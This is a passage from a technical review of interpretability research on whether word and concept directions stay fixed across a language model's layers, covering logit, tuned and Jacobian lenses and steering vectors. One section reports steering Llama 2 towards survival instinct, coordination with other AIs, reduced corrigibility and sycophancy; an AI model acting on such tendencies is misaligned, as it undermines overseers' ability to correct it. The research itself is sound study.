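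The penalties were also higher when a translator moved from a layer with the outlier dimensions to one without them than when it moved the other way. A translator may learn to rely on coordinates that are always large, much as a probe relies on its offset, and fail when they are missing. But the layers with the outliers are also the later ones, and earlier activations contain less information about the final prediction, which alone would produce the same kind of asymmetry. Suppose the best possible translator has an error of 5 at layer 3 and 3 at layer 20. The layer 20 translator cannot do better than 5 on layer 3 activations, so its penalty is at least 2 even if the two layers use identical coordinates. In the opposite direction, the error could fall from 5 to 3, giving a penalty of −2. Low penalties in both directions are therefore stronger evidence that two layers share coordinates than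 a high penalty in one direction is evidence that the coordinates drift.

Another experiment supports the view that the residual stream changes slowly from layer to layer. Belrose and colleagues removed one layer of Pythia 6.9B at a time, so that the next layer received the stream one step early. Only removing the first layer did serious damage. The other layers could evidently use activations from one layer further back, which would be hard to explain if each of them re-encoded everything.

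### A change of coordinates or a prediction

The learned matrix is trained only to match the model's final output. It can do this by translating between two layers' encodings, but also by predicting what later layers will compute. An invented model with two coordinates shows how these could be confused. The first coordinate is 1 when the text is about France, and the second is 1 when the next word should be "Paris". At layer 10, a question about the French capital has the activation (1, 0), because the model has identified the country but not the answer. A later layer detects the first coordinate and adds (0, 1), which gives (1, 1).

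A translator for layer 10 can match the final output with the matrix whose rows are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which turns (1, 0) into (1, 1). By the formula above, the reading direction for "Paris" at layer 10 is then (1, 1), 45 degrees away from its final direction (0, 1). Both coordinates mean the same thing throughout the model, so the model's own direction for "Paris" has not turned. The angle appears because the translator has learned a fact about geography that the later layer supplies.

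Prompts that need an intermediate step should show whether a tuned lens matrix changes coordinates or predicts later computation. To name the currency of the country whose capital is Paris, for instance, a model might first compute "France". A change of coordinates would make "France" visible at the layers that represent it, but a matrix that predicts later computation would show the currency. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites findings that the tuned lens tends to show the final answer rather than the intermediate step on such prompts, and Barez and colleagues add that it does so more than the logit lens. The Jacobian lens, a newer method from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), is partly meant to correct for changes between layers without training on the final answer.

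The problem is clearer with more powerful decoders. Billa trained a small non-linear network to correct Gemma-2-2B's activations before the unembedding. On prompts such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday", it predicted the correct continuation more than half the time at layer 1, while the logit lens did not reach 10 percent until layer 19. Billa concludes that the answer is already present in a non-linear form. But the stream at layer 1 certainly contains "Wednesday", and a network trained on many such sequences could learn to supply "Thursday" itself, as could a linear translator.

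Belrose and colleagues checked whether their lens uses the same information as the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they searched for the directions that matter most to the tuned lens, then replaced the activations' component along each direction with its average and measured how much the model's output changed. Directions that mattered more to the lens also mattered more to the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89, and none mattered to the lens alone. This rules out a lens that uses information the model doesn't, but the lens could still be predicting later computation, because removing the "France" coordinate in the example would also disrupt both the lens and the model.

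If a translator only converted coordinates, we might expect steering toward an answer to work well at the layers where the translator decodes that answer well. For five kinds of prompt in Gemma-2-2B, Billa built a difference-of-means vector for one answer at each layer, added it, and found the layer where it raised that answer's probability most. The table compares that layer with the layers where each lens was most accurate.

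| Prompts | Best layer for steering | Logit lens's best layer (share of maximum effect) | Tuned lens's best layer (share of maximum effect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies | 24 | 24 (100%) | 21 (8%) |
| Arithmetic | 23 | 23 (100%) | 25 (−2%) |
| Sequences | 24 | 24 (100%) | 21 (47%) |
| Word forms and opposites | 23 | 24 (99.7%) | 22 (88%) |
| Geography | 22 | 25 (0.1%) | 22 (100%) |

The tuned lens decoded answers two to five layers earlier than the logit lens, but was usually worse for choosing which layer to steer. This fits the idea that it decodes the parts of an answer before the model has combined them. The evidence is thin, because three of the five vectors came from only 3, 4 and 10 prompts with the target answer. The comparison also favors the logit lens, because both its accuracy and the effect of steering increase with depth. Over all layers and prompt types, the correlation between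 logit-lens accuracy and steering effect fell from 0.78 to 0.51 after Billa controlled for depth.

### Information that the unembedding misses

Both lenses translate activations into next-token predictions, so they can miss information that a model holds in another form. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) studied a model that had to count items in a text. A linear probe recovered the count almost perfectly (R² = 0.997) from activations averaged over the items' positions. The logit lens found the right number in at most 23.4 percent of cases from those activations, and in 41.6 percent at the position where the model had to answer. The model answered correctly only 38.6 percent of the time. The item activations encoded the count in a direction that the unembedding does not read, and the model's later layers mostly failed to move it into a direction that the unembedding reads.

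How much the logit lens reveals varies considerably between models. *Senses Wide Shut* (2026) examined eight models that process text, images and sound. In five of them, the logit lens revealed the correct answer in the middle layers. In the other three, it revealed almost nothing at any layer, although trained linear probes recovered the relevant signal with 83 to 99 percent accuracy.

Activations that the logit lens can't decode into meaningful words may still resemble other activations inside the model. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors for image patches with a large set of vectors that the same language model had produced at eight layers for words in sentences. Across 15 models, a GPT-5 judge found matching words for 68 percent of the image vectors by looking at their nearest neighbours, against 24 percent with the logit lens. Image vectors at the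 input and in early layers were most similar to text vectors from the middle layers. These layers evidently share a format for many concepts, though it differs from the output format.

Function vectors can steer a model towards answers that the lenses cannot find. To make one, Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, averaged a model's activations over 15 inputs with worked examples of a task, such as countries followed by their capitals, and subtracted the average over 15 inputs without examples. Adding the difference to the activations for a new prompt can make the model perform the task. Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked but the logit lens could not find the answer, although Nadaf had expected the lens to fail wherever steering failed. For capitals in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a vector added at layer 4 gave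 88 percent accuracy, but the right token was among the lens's top ten predictions in only 5.6 percent of cases, even at the lens's best layer.

Nadaf then used a tuned lens to check whether the middle layers merely used different coordinates. It resolved one of 14 such cases (the tuned-lens comparison counted four more than the main one), and Nadaf concluded that different coordinates were not the explanation. But this tuned lens was diagonal, so it could rescale each coordinate and add an offset but could not mix coordinates. It therefore could not have corrected a rotation, such as one that turns (1, 0) into (0, 1). It also had about 8,000 parameters per layer in Llama, compared with 16.8 million for a full matrix, and Nadaf trained it to reproduce the final activation instead of the final prediction. The result rules out differences of scale and offset but gives little evidence about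 whether directions rotate between layers.

A non-linear probe recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 original cases. Nadaf takes this as a sign of non-linear encoding, but such a probe can also undo a rotation. Without a full linear map, one cannot tell whether the probe undid a rotation or read a non-linear encoding. Three of the five remaining cases involve object colours, which have so few possible answers that a control probe trained on shuffled labels did just as well.

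The steering and decoding results are also hard to compare. The 5.6 percent figure for capitals comes from layer 32, the last layer, where the lens output is in effect the model's own next-token prediction. So without the function vector, the model rarely had the capital among its ten most likely next tokens, which can explain the low figure without a hidden encoding. The scoring was also more lenient for steering, which succeeded if the answer appeared anywhere in the first five generated tokens, while the lens was scored only on the very next token. This may be why the lens still reached only 7.8 percent for capitals after Nadaf added the vector.

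Independently of these comparisons, Nadaf also applied the unembedding to the function vectors themselves. The highest-scoring tokens were mostly fragments unrelated to the task, even for vectors that steered with over 90 percent accuracy. The vectors also worked best in fairly early layers, often more than 20 layers before an answer became readable. A direction that means "name the capital" does not have to point towards any capital, or any other word, so it could stay the same through many layers without either lens detecting it.

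### Three phases in newer models

In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) give the most detailed account of how translators change with depth. They trained tuned lenses with full matrices for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. At each layer, they subtracted the identity from the learned matrix to isolate the lens's correction, then found the residual-stream directions to which this correction responds most strongly. They kept the top few percent of these directions as a subspace and measured its overlap with the next layer's subspace, from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical).

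In all eight models, the overlap rose over the early layers, stayed nearly level and then fell towards the end. On average, these three phases covered about 20, 59 and 21 percent of the depth. Deeper models had a longer middle phase, while the early and last phases kept roughly the same number of layers. During the middle phase, the tuned lens's top prediction came to match the model's final prediction at about 56 percent of positions, compared with only 3 to 10 percent for the logit lens. The logit lens improved to between 30 and 50 percent in the last phase. Most of the change into output coordinates therefore seems to happen in the last fifth of the network, which fits the sharp change in covariance that Belrose and colleagues saw at the final layer.

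The tuned lens's accuracy at early layers needs cautious interpretation. At the first layer, it already predicted the model's final top token at between a fifth and a third of positions. Lombardo and colleagues interpret this as predictive information that is present but not aligned with the unembedding. It could also result from the translator having learned which token usually follows the current one, since the stream at that depth still consists largely of the current token's embedding.

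The long middle phase is the lenses' best evidence of stability, but it concerns subspaces rather than single directions. If two tokens' directions rotate within the plane they span, the overlap stays at 1 even after each direction has turned by 90 degrees. An overlap well above zero is also weak evidence by itself, because two random subspaces that each contain 15 percent of the dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.39. The fall in overlap at the end is ambiguous because the subspace contains the directions that need the most correction. Less correction is needed near the output, so the subspace's leading directions may shift even if the tokens' own directions do not.

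## Tracing word directions through Claude with the Jacobian lens

The tuned lens may not separate a change of coordinates from a prediction of what later layers will compute. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published an alternative, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It measures how a small change at one layer affects the end of the model, and uses the result to give every vocabulary token a direction at every layer. They applied it mainly to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key tests on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

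### From derivatives to directions

A small push on the residual stream at layer l and position t passes through the remaining layers and changes the final residual stream, both at position t and, through attention, at later positions. For small pushes the relationship is close to linear, so a matrix of derivatives, called the Jacobian, describes it. Gurnee and colleagues computed this matrix on 1,000 passages of 128 tokens and averaged it over passages, over the positions of the push and over the positions where its effect appears:

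J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t), with t′ at or after t

For Sonnet 4.5 they stopped at the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes made the results noisier. To read an activation, they multiply it by J(l) and apply the usual final normalisation and unembedding. With w(v) again standing for token v's unembedding column, the token's direction at layer l is

J(l)ᵀw(v)

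The logit lens is equivalent to setting J(l) to the identity matrix, which gives each token the same direction at every layer. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes J(l)ᵀw(v) as the direction that most strongly promotes the token. Its dot product with an activation approximates the token's score, which makes it a reading direction. To the extent that the average matrix is accurate, it is also the most efficient writing direction, because a small change to the activation along it raises the score more than any other change of the same length.

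A two-dimensional example shows how a token can have different directions at different layers with the same effect. Suppose the final direction for "spider" is (0, 1), the layers between 10 and 20 turn every vector (x, y) into (−y, x), a quarter turn, and the layers after 20 change nothing. Adding (1, 0) at layer 10 adds (0, 1) at layer 20, which raises the score of "spider" by 1. Adding (0, 1) directly at layer 20 raises it by the same amount. The Jacobian lens therefore gives "spider" the direction (1, 0) at layer 10 and (0, 1) at layer 20. The cosine between these directions is 0, but adding each at its own layer has the same effect on the output. The logit lens would use (0, 1) at layer 10 too, so it would give the activation (1, 0) a "spider" score of 0 even though that activation raises the final score by 1.

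The Jacobian also includes what later layers compute, so it could in principle lead to the same mistake as the tuned lens. Averaging it over many texts mostly removes steps that the model takes only occasionally, but steps that it takes in nearly every text stay in the matrix. In the earlier example, a later layer turned (1, 0), for France, into (1, 1), and the tuned lens gave "Paris" the direction (1, 1) at layer 10. But the model doesn't need the capital in most texts about France. If the later layer takes this step in only one text out of 50, the average matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (0.02, 1), and the direction for "Paris" at layer 10 is (0.02, 1), about one degree from its final direction. The lens then scores the activation (1, 0) as 0.02 for "Paris" and, if the column for "France" is (1, 0), as 1 for "France".

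Claude behaved as this example would predict. On a prompt that required it to identify Mars and then give the planet's colour, the Jacobian lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" at successive depths. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38 percent of the way through the model onwards.

### A middle band of layers

Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them from 0 to 100, so layer 38 is 38 percent of the way through. Before about layer 38, Sonnet 4.5's readouts were mostly noise. Between about layers 38 and 92, the top tokens often named something the model was working on but not writing. In one test, the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while it copied a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the readout went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" as depth increased. In the last few layers it changed to "edly", the rest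 of the word.

The boundaries appear at similar depths in several statistics. Around layer 38, the token directions spread out from a small subspace to most of the residual stream, and neighbouring positions began to share the same top token. Near the end of the network, the lens's next-token accuracy rose steeply.

All these statistics depend on the lens, so the early noise might only mean that the average Jacobian is a poor guide to distant layers. One experiment without the lens supports the first boundary. In 40 sentences and for 16 pairs of countries, Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's starting vector with a mixture of two countries' vectors in varying proportions. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other as the proportions changed. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country until the proportions reached a threshold, then switched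 abruptly to the other. The model's processing therefore changes at about that depth, but the experiment does not show whether the countries' directions change too. Gurnee and colleagues also leave open whether the early layers hold readable content that their lens does not detect.

### How far the directions turn

Gurnee and colleagues used centred kernel alignment, which measures how closely the similarities between tokens at one layer match those at another. For instance, the score is higher if "France" is close to "Spain" and far from "seven" at both layers. They found three groups of layers with similar geometry: roughly the first third, a long middle group and a small late one. The boundaries were more gradual in some models, and sampling only 25 layers made them look sharper than they are.

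If every token kept its direction between two layers, the layers' alignment would be perfect, so the differences between the groups show that directions did change. High alignment within a group is evidence for a shared map but not for fixed directions, because rotating all the tokens' directions together would not lower it. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* notes that, apart from overall scaling, a change of coordinates preserves the angles between token directions only if it is a rotation, so stretching the space unevenly would alter the geometry.

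Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens, which uses a token's output direction at every layer. The cosine between the two lenses' vectors at layer l therefore measures how closely the token's direction at that layer matches its final direction. Averaged over the vocabulary, this cosine was near 0 up to about layer 33, climbed to around 0.7 by layer 58 and approached 1 in the last few layers. They do not report the cosine between a token's directions at two intermediate layers.

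A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees. If a token's direction is perpendicular to its output direction at layer 38 and 46 degrees from it at layer 58, it must have turned by at least 44 degrees between those layers. Both layers are in the middle group, where the tokens' similarities to one another are fairly stable, so many tokens may have turned together.

The cosines near 0 in the early layers are weaker evidence of drift. The Jacobian lens's directions there lie in a small subspace, which by itself lowers the cosine. If a matrix only projected each output direction onto k of d dimensions, the cosine between a typical direction and its projection would be about √(k/d), or 0.1 for one percent of the dimensions. The tuned lens's directions have a cosine of around 0.9 with the output directions in the same layers, but this is weak evidence of stability because the lens's matrix starts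 training as the identity and barely changes at these depths. Nearly all the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens there comes from its constant offset. Neither result establishes what happens to a token's direction in the first third of Claude.

### Exchanging one word for another

To test whether the model uses these directions, Gurnee and colleagues swapped pairs of tokens in its activations. They expressed the part of each activation that lies in the plane of the two tokens' directions as a combination of those directions, swapped the two coefficients, and left the rest of the activation unchanged. They did this at every token position over a range of layers. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" with "ant" changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, the answer changed to match the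 swap 54 percent of the time for Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the intermediate took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17 percent of the model's depth. This is evidence against the possibility that the intermediate's direction worked only because it already contained some of the answer, for example if the direction for "spider" included a little of the direction for "8". If that were the reason, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

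The same swap can also change several kinds of answer. Replacing "France" with "China" changed Sonnet 4.5's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) points out that if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each question, the swap would have changed at most one answer. Across 16 types of question, swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and in 101 at double strength. At normal strength, they worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of the 48 with numbers.

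Each layer's swap used that layer's own directions, so these results do not show whether the layer 40 direction for "France" would work at layer 80. The closest test compares the Jacobian lens with the logit lens, which uses the same directions at every layer. In all three Claude models, swaps along the Jacobian lens's directions changed the answer substantially more often than swaps along the logit lens's. On prompts with an intermediate step, removing an activation's component along the Jacobian lens's direction also disturbed the output about twice as much as removing its component along the logit lens's direction. A separate direction for each layer therefore matches what the middle layers use better than a single direction taken from the output.

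A token's direction can also play different roles at different depths. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model sentences that implied something without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and asked it to name either the country or a different one. Removing the direction for "France" at layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Removing it at layers 38 to 54 hardly affected naming, but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country. Across 63 such items, the early direction seemed to help the model track what to avoid, while the late one helped it say the word.

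These token directions differ considerably from those found by difference-of-means methods. Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors with the "Tell me about" recipe described earlier and approximated each with a combination of 16 token directions. The combination accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 percent of the vector's squared length, a cosine of about 0.25. They then tested swaps of equal size in a task where the model outputs the name of an item it has selected. Swapping the token-direction part brought the new item into the top five outputs in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the remainder. A concept's difference-of-means direction could therefore change between layers while the part used to output the concept's name kept its direction, or the reverse.

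### Open models and Mamba

Anthropic released the code for the Jacobian lens, and others have since tried it on open models. *J-Space* (2026) applied it to Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer Google model, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24. The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. This is a single prompt, but the pattern matches Claude's. GPT-2 may be an exception, since *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports a failure on that model.

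Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, tested the Jacobian lens on Mamba models, which carry information between tokens in a recurrent state. They also tested it on Pythia 2.8B, a transformer, and Nemotron 3.5, which combines Mamba layers with attention. In Pythia, the lens recovered unstated intermediate steps better than the logit and tuned lenses did, but in Nemotron it beat the logit lens on only one of six types of task.

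They also adapted the lens to read Mamba's recurrent state, and in Mamba-2 this version beat the residual-stream version on all six. On a question about the U.S. state where the Space Needle stands, "Seattle" dropped out of the residual stream's top 100 tokens at every layer while the model processed "its northern border", then returned at the last position. In one layer's recurrent state, the lens ranked "Seattle" first throughout. In such models, a probe on the residual stream can miss a concept because it is stored elsewhere, even though its direction hasn't changed.

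Exchanging tokens was much less effective in these models. The table gives the results for 90 questions with an intermediate step and for 192 trials like the one with France and China. Wang and Reid edited only the residual stream in Pythia, and both the residual stream and the recurrent state in the other models.

| Model | Correct before the swap (of 90) | Answer followed the swap (of 90) | Answer followed the swap (of 192) |
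|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 19 | 5 | 13 |
| Mamba-1 2.8B | 20 | 6 | 30 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | 25 | 7 | 12 |
| Mamba-3 1.5B | 27 | 6 | 23 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 49 | 15 | 29 |

Most of these models answered few of the questions correctly before any swap, which limits what a swap could achieve. Wang and Reid quote their earlier results for Qwen3.6-27B, a larger transformer, where a slightly different edit worked on 47 of 90 questions and in 80 of 192 trials. Those rates are much closer to Claude's, so the weak results may have more to do with the models' ability than with the lens.

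Another edit always pushes from the old concept towards the new one. It brought the new word into Mamba-2's top five outputs in 333 of 335 trials, while the exchange did so in 114. But on questions with an intermediate step, this edit often made the models output the new concept instead of the answer that followed from it, so a direction that reliably makes a model output a word may not be the one it uses to reason about the concept.

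### What the average leaves out

If a direction raises a token's score by 1 in half of all texts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, its average effect is zero and the lens does not detect it, even though the model may use it in every text. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) proposes modified lenses to isolate effects that vary with context.

The average also mixes effects on the current token with effects on later ones. An early layer can influence later tokens through many more attention blocks than a layer near the end can, so a token's direction could appear to turn only because the mixture changes with depth. Gurnee and colleagues tried restricting the lens to either current or later tokens, and both versions recovered intermediate steps about as well, but this does not show that the two versions give the same directions.

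Sampling error is probably a smaller problem. The lens outperformed the logit and tuned lenses with only 10 passages. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* reproduced a published lens for Qwen3.5-4B with new code, reaching a cosine of 0.9984 over 12 tokens. Both lenses used the same data recipe of 25 documents, so this mainly checks the code, and the noise ceiling could be lower for different texts.

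The lens also covers only single-token concepts. "Blackmail" appears as the fragment "black", and the failed swaps with numbers may mean that Claude's directions for small numbers do not match those of the number tokens. To include longer words, Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations from passages that stop just before a given word, then applied the formula (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ that Sadeghi and Becker used to move between probes and differences of means. Exchanging "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" with these directions changed the composer's nationality from Russian to German, while swapping the fragments "tch" and "beeth" did not. But like the tuned lens, this method sometimes showed the final answer too early, a problem the Jacobian was meant to avoid.

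## Moving steering vectors between layers

Gurnee and colleagues' swaps in Claude did not settle whether a direction from one layer works at another. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) checked this directly with the effect test in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, using steering vectors for seven behaviours of Llama 2 7B Chat, a 32-layer model from Meta. The vectors kept their effect at many other layers, and the researchers concluded that their directions were not specific to a layer. However, vectors that other researchers trained to improve mathematical reasoning do seem to be specific to a layer.

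### Behaviour vectors in Llama 2

Contrastive activation addition uses multiple-choice questions with two answers, one showing a behaviour and the other its opposite. For corrigibility, the willingness to let humans change the model, one question asks whether the model consents to using more slang. The researchers append the letter of one answer to the question, record the activation at that letter, and repeat this with the other letter. The steering vector is the difference between the two activations, averaged over all questions. It is therefore a difference of means in which the paired texts differ by a single token. Each behaviour had between 290 and 1,000 questions.

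They steered the model by adding the vector, multiplied by 1 or −1, at every token position after the user's prompt. They then measured the probability that the model gave to the answer showing the behaviour, averaged over 50 new questions. They tried each layer's own vector at that layer and found the largest effects at layer 13 and its neighbours. The table gives the results at layer 13.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
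|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Corrigibility | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Hallucination | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Myopic reward (preferring less now to more later) | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Refusal | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Survival instinct | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user) | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

Subtracting the vector lowered all seven scores, but adding it raised only five.

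Panickssery and colleagues then compared the vectors they had built for the same behaviour at different layers. Cosine similarity was highest between neighbouring layers and fell with distance, but more slowly in the second half of the model. They illustrate this with myopic reward in the 7B and 13B models. They attribute the slower decline to the representation converging once the model has extracted the information it needs to describe an abstract concept.

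The same pattern can arise without convergence. Suppose each layer adds a component of length 1 to the difference of means, at right angles to all earlier components. After k layers, the difference has length √k, and its cosine with the difference after a later layer m is √(k/m). This is 0.71 between layers 4 and 8, but 0.93 between layers 24 and 28. Later layers add as much as early ones, but each addition is a smaller share of a longer vector. As with addition and replacement, we cannot distinguish the two explanations from cosines alone.

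Sampling noise could also raise the cosines, because the vectors for all layers come from the same questions. A quirk of those questions can push the vectors at layers 13 and 14 in the same direction. A noise ceiling computed from separate sets of questions would not include this shared error.

Some independent evidence suggests that very early layers differ from the rest. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compared vectors built on different question sets, each at the layer where it worked best. In Gemma-3 12B, three of the vectors had cosines of 0.72 to 0.91 with one another, while a fourth, from layer 3, aligned with none of them. The vectors that failed to align in such comparisons all came from layers 1 to 7. The question set changed along with the layer, so either could be the cause.

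### Adding the layer-13 vector elsewhere

Panickssery and colleagues took the vectors from layer 13 and added them at earlier and later layers. The vectors still steered the model, and at some earlier layers they had a larger effect than at layer 13. The effect dropped steeply around layer 17. The researchers suggest that by then the model has already used the relevant information for further processing, so changing it has less influence.

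If a steering vector from one layer also works at an earlier layer, that is weak evidence that the two layers share a direction. Suppose layer 8 represents refusal along (1, 0) and layer 13 represents it along (0, 1). If we add (0, 1) at layer 8, the skip connection carries it to layer 13, where it can act much as if we had added it there. The vector would then steer the model from layer 8 even though the two layers' directions are orthogonal.

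When a vector is added at layer 8 instead of layer 13, the layers in between also respond to it and can strengthen or weaken it. A larger effect at layer 8 therefore wouldn't show that the direction suits layer 8 better.

Panickssery and colleagues also plotted activations along the two directions of greatest variance. Texts with and without refusal separated suddenly at layer 10, and the separation for the other behaviours also appeared about a third of the way through the model. This suggests that earlier layers do not yet represent these behaviours clearly, in which case a layer-13 vector added to those layers presumably works because later layers use it. The behaviours could still be separable in early layers along directions that the plots did not show.

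Moving a vector to a later layer is more informative, because the layers in between don't process it. The layer-13 vectors still worked at layers 14 to 16, which is good evidence that their directions remain usable for at least a few layers. The drop around layer 17 is harder to interpret, because the direction may have changed, the layers that respond to it may already have run, or the vector may have been too small.

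### Dose

Panickssery and colleagues scaled the vectors for different behaviours to the same length but did not adjust them for how residual-stream norms grow with depth. They acknowledge that using a constant multiplier could have affected which layers looked best.

A rough calculation suggests that norm growth matters more for the early layers than for the drop at layer 17. If norms in Llama 2 grew by 4.5 percent per layer, as in GPT-2 XL, a layer-13 vector would be 42 percent larger relative to the stream at layer 5 than at layer 13, and only 16 percent smaller at layer 17. Norms would have to grow by 19 percent per layer to halve the vector's relative size between layers 13 and 17. They may grow faster in Llama 2 than in GPT-2 XL, but a gradual decline in relative size does not easily explain a steep drop in effect.

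Comparing different layers' own vectors is a larger problem, because the vectors' lengths vary too. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), the raw difference-of-means vectors varied more than 100-fold in length across layers. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) warns that one fixed strength could be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another, so it sets the added vector's length to a fraction of the current activation's length. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) also scales by the residual norm.

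The risk-taking study instead uses multiples of the standard deviation of activations along the steering direction. This can give different results from scaling by activation length. Suppose activations have length 50 at layer 10 and 100 at layer 20, and their standard deviations along the direction are 2 and 10. A dose of 10 percent of the length is then 2.5 standard deviations at layer 10 but only one at layer 20. So "the same dose" at two layers has no single correct meaning.

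In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested the same seven behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat and three other models of similar size. One experiment fixed the steering strength at 20 percent of the average activation length and compared seven depths. At each depth, Raj added that layer's own vector for one behaviour and measured the change in each of the other six. The average size of the change was about 0.036 in probability at 42 percent of the model's depth, and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other six depths, including 50 percent. In a 32-layer model, 42 percent is about layer 13 and 50 percent is about layer 15 or 16.

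The effect of steering can therefore fall sharply just past its peak even when the relative dose is constant and each layer has its own vector. The drop at layer 17 may thus not be due to a smaller dose or an outdated direction, which supports Panickssery and colleagues' explanation. However, the experiment averages over four models. It also measures side effects on other behaviours, which could shrink at later layers while the vectors still strongly affect their own behaviours.

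The best layers for steering also depend on the model. Raj selected layers 11 to 13 for Llama 2 but layers 17 to 19 of 28 for Qwen2.5 7B. Billa tested steering towards particular entities in Gemma-2-2B and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, and found that steering at the middle layer had no effect in either model, while steering at a layer chosen with the logit lens did have an effect. A vector moved to the middle layer of such a model could therefore fail even if the concept's direction had not changed.

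### Vectors trained for mathematical reasoning

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, found steering vectors by training them instead of averaging activations. They wanted to know how reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, improves mathematical reasoning. They froze the model, added a vector that started at zero to the output of one layer, and adjusted only this vector until the model solved more problems. They did this separately for every layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 28 layers, and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32.

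A single vector produced most of the accuracy gain of full training at nearly every layer. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen's accuracy was 14.3 percent before training and 43.8 percent after training all its weights. With one vector, it reached between 35.1 and 40.1 percent at 25 of the 28 layers. Llama's accuracy rose from 11.7 to 26.4 percent with full training, and reached between 20.1 and 24.7 percent with one vector at every layer except the last.

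The results may be so similar because all the vectors do the same thing. A vector added at layer 13 might turn into layer 18's vector by the time it reaches layer 18. To test this, Sinii and colleagues ran the model on the same text with and without the early vector and measured the difference in activations at a later layer, called the shift. The shift includes what remains of the added vector and the changes it causes in the outputs of the layers in between.

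Their first measure is the average cosine between the shift and the vector trained at the later layer. It allows for drift because it uses the early vector after the model has transformed it. A high value would mean that the transformed vector points in a similar direction to the later layer's vector. Their second measure is the average cosine between each token's shift and the mean shift over all tokens. It is high if the early vector shifts every token in a similar direction, whether or not that direction matches the later layer's vector.

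The first measure fell quickly with distance. For the vector trained at layer 13 of Qwen, it was 0.55 at the next layer and 0.16 five layers later. The second measure fell more slowly, from 0.86 to 0.60. The shifts thus kept a common direction, but it differed from that of the later layer's vector.

The first measure is low partly because the shifts vary between tokens. Each shift is the mean shift plus a remainder that averages to zero. If the shifts have similar lengths, the first measure equals the second measure multiplied by the cosine between the mean shift and the later layer's vector. Dividing the first measure by the second therefore estimates how well the mean shift aligns with the later vector. The last column of the table gives this estimate for vectors trained at layer 13.

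| Model and later layer | Shift and later layer's vector | Shift and mean shift | Mean shift and later layer's vector (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, layer 14 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Qwen, layer 15 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Qwen, layer 18 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Llama, layer 14 | 0.27 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Llama, layer 15 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Llama, layer 18 | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.19 |

Even after this correction, the mean shift is far from the later layer's vector within five layers.

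But a low cosine could also mean that a layer has many equally good directions and that training happened to find different ones. Sinii and colleagues cite an earlier report of more than 800 mutually orthogonal vectors that all made a model write code. They therefore trained two more vectors at each of layers 14 and 15 of Qwen, each orthogonal to those already trained at that layer. Accuracy fell with each additional vector. They concluded that the original direction was special, and that vectors at different layers improve reasoning through different mechanisms.

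This makes it less likely that the directions differ only by chance, but it does not fully establish that the mechanisms differ. An early vector's shift varies from token to token, whereas the orthogonal vectors added the same amount at every token, so their failure is only weak evidence about the early vector. Cosines also ignore length. The shift from layer 8 has a cosine of 0.18 with the vector trained at layer 14. If the shift were five times as long as that vector, its component along the vector would be 5 × 0.18 = 0.9 times the vector's length. The early vector could then work partly through the same direction, despite the low cosine.

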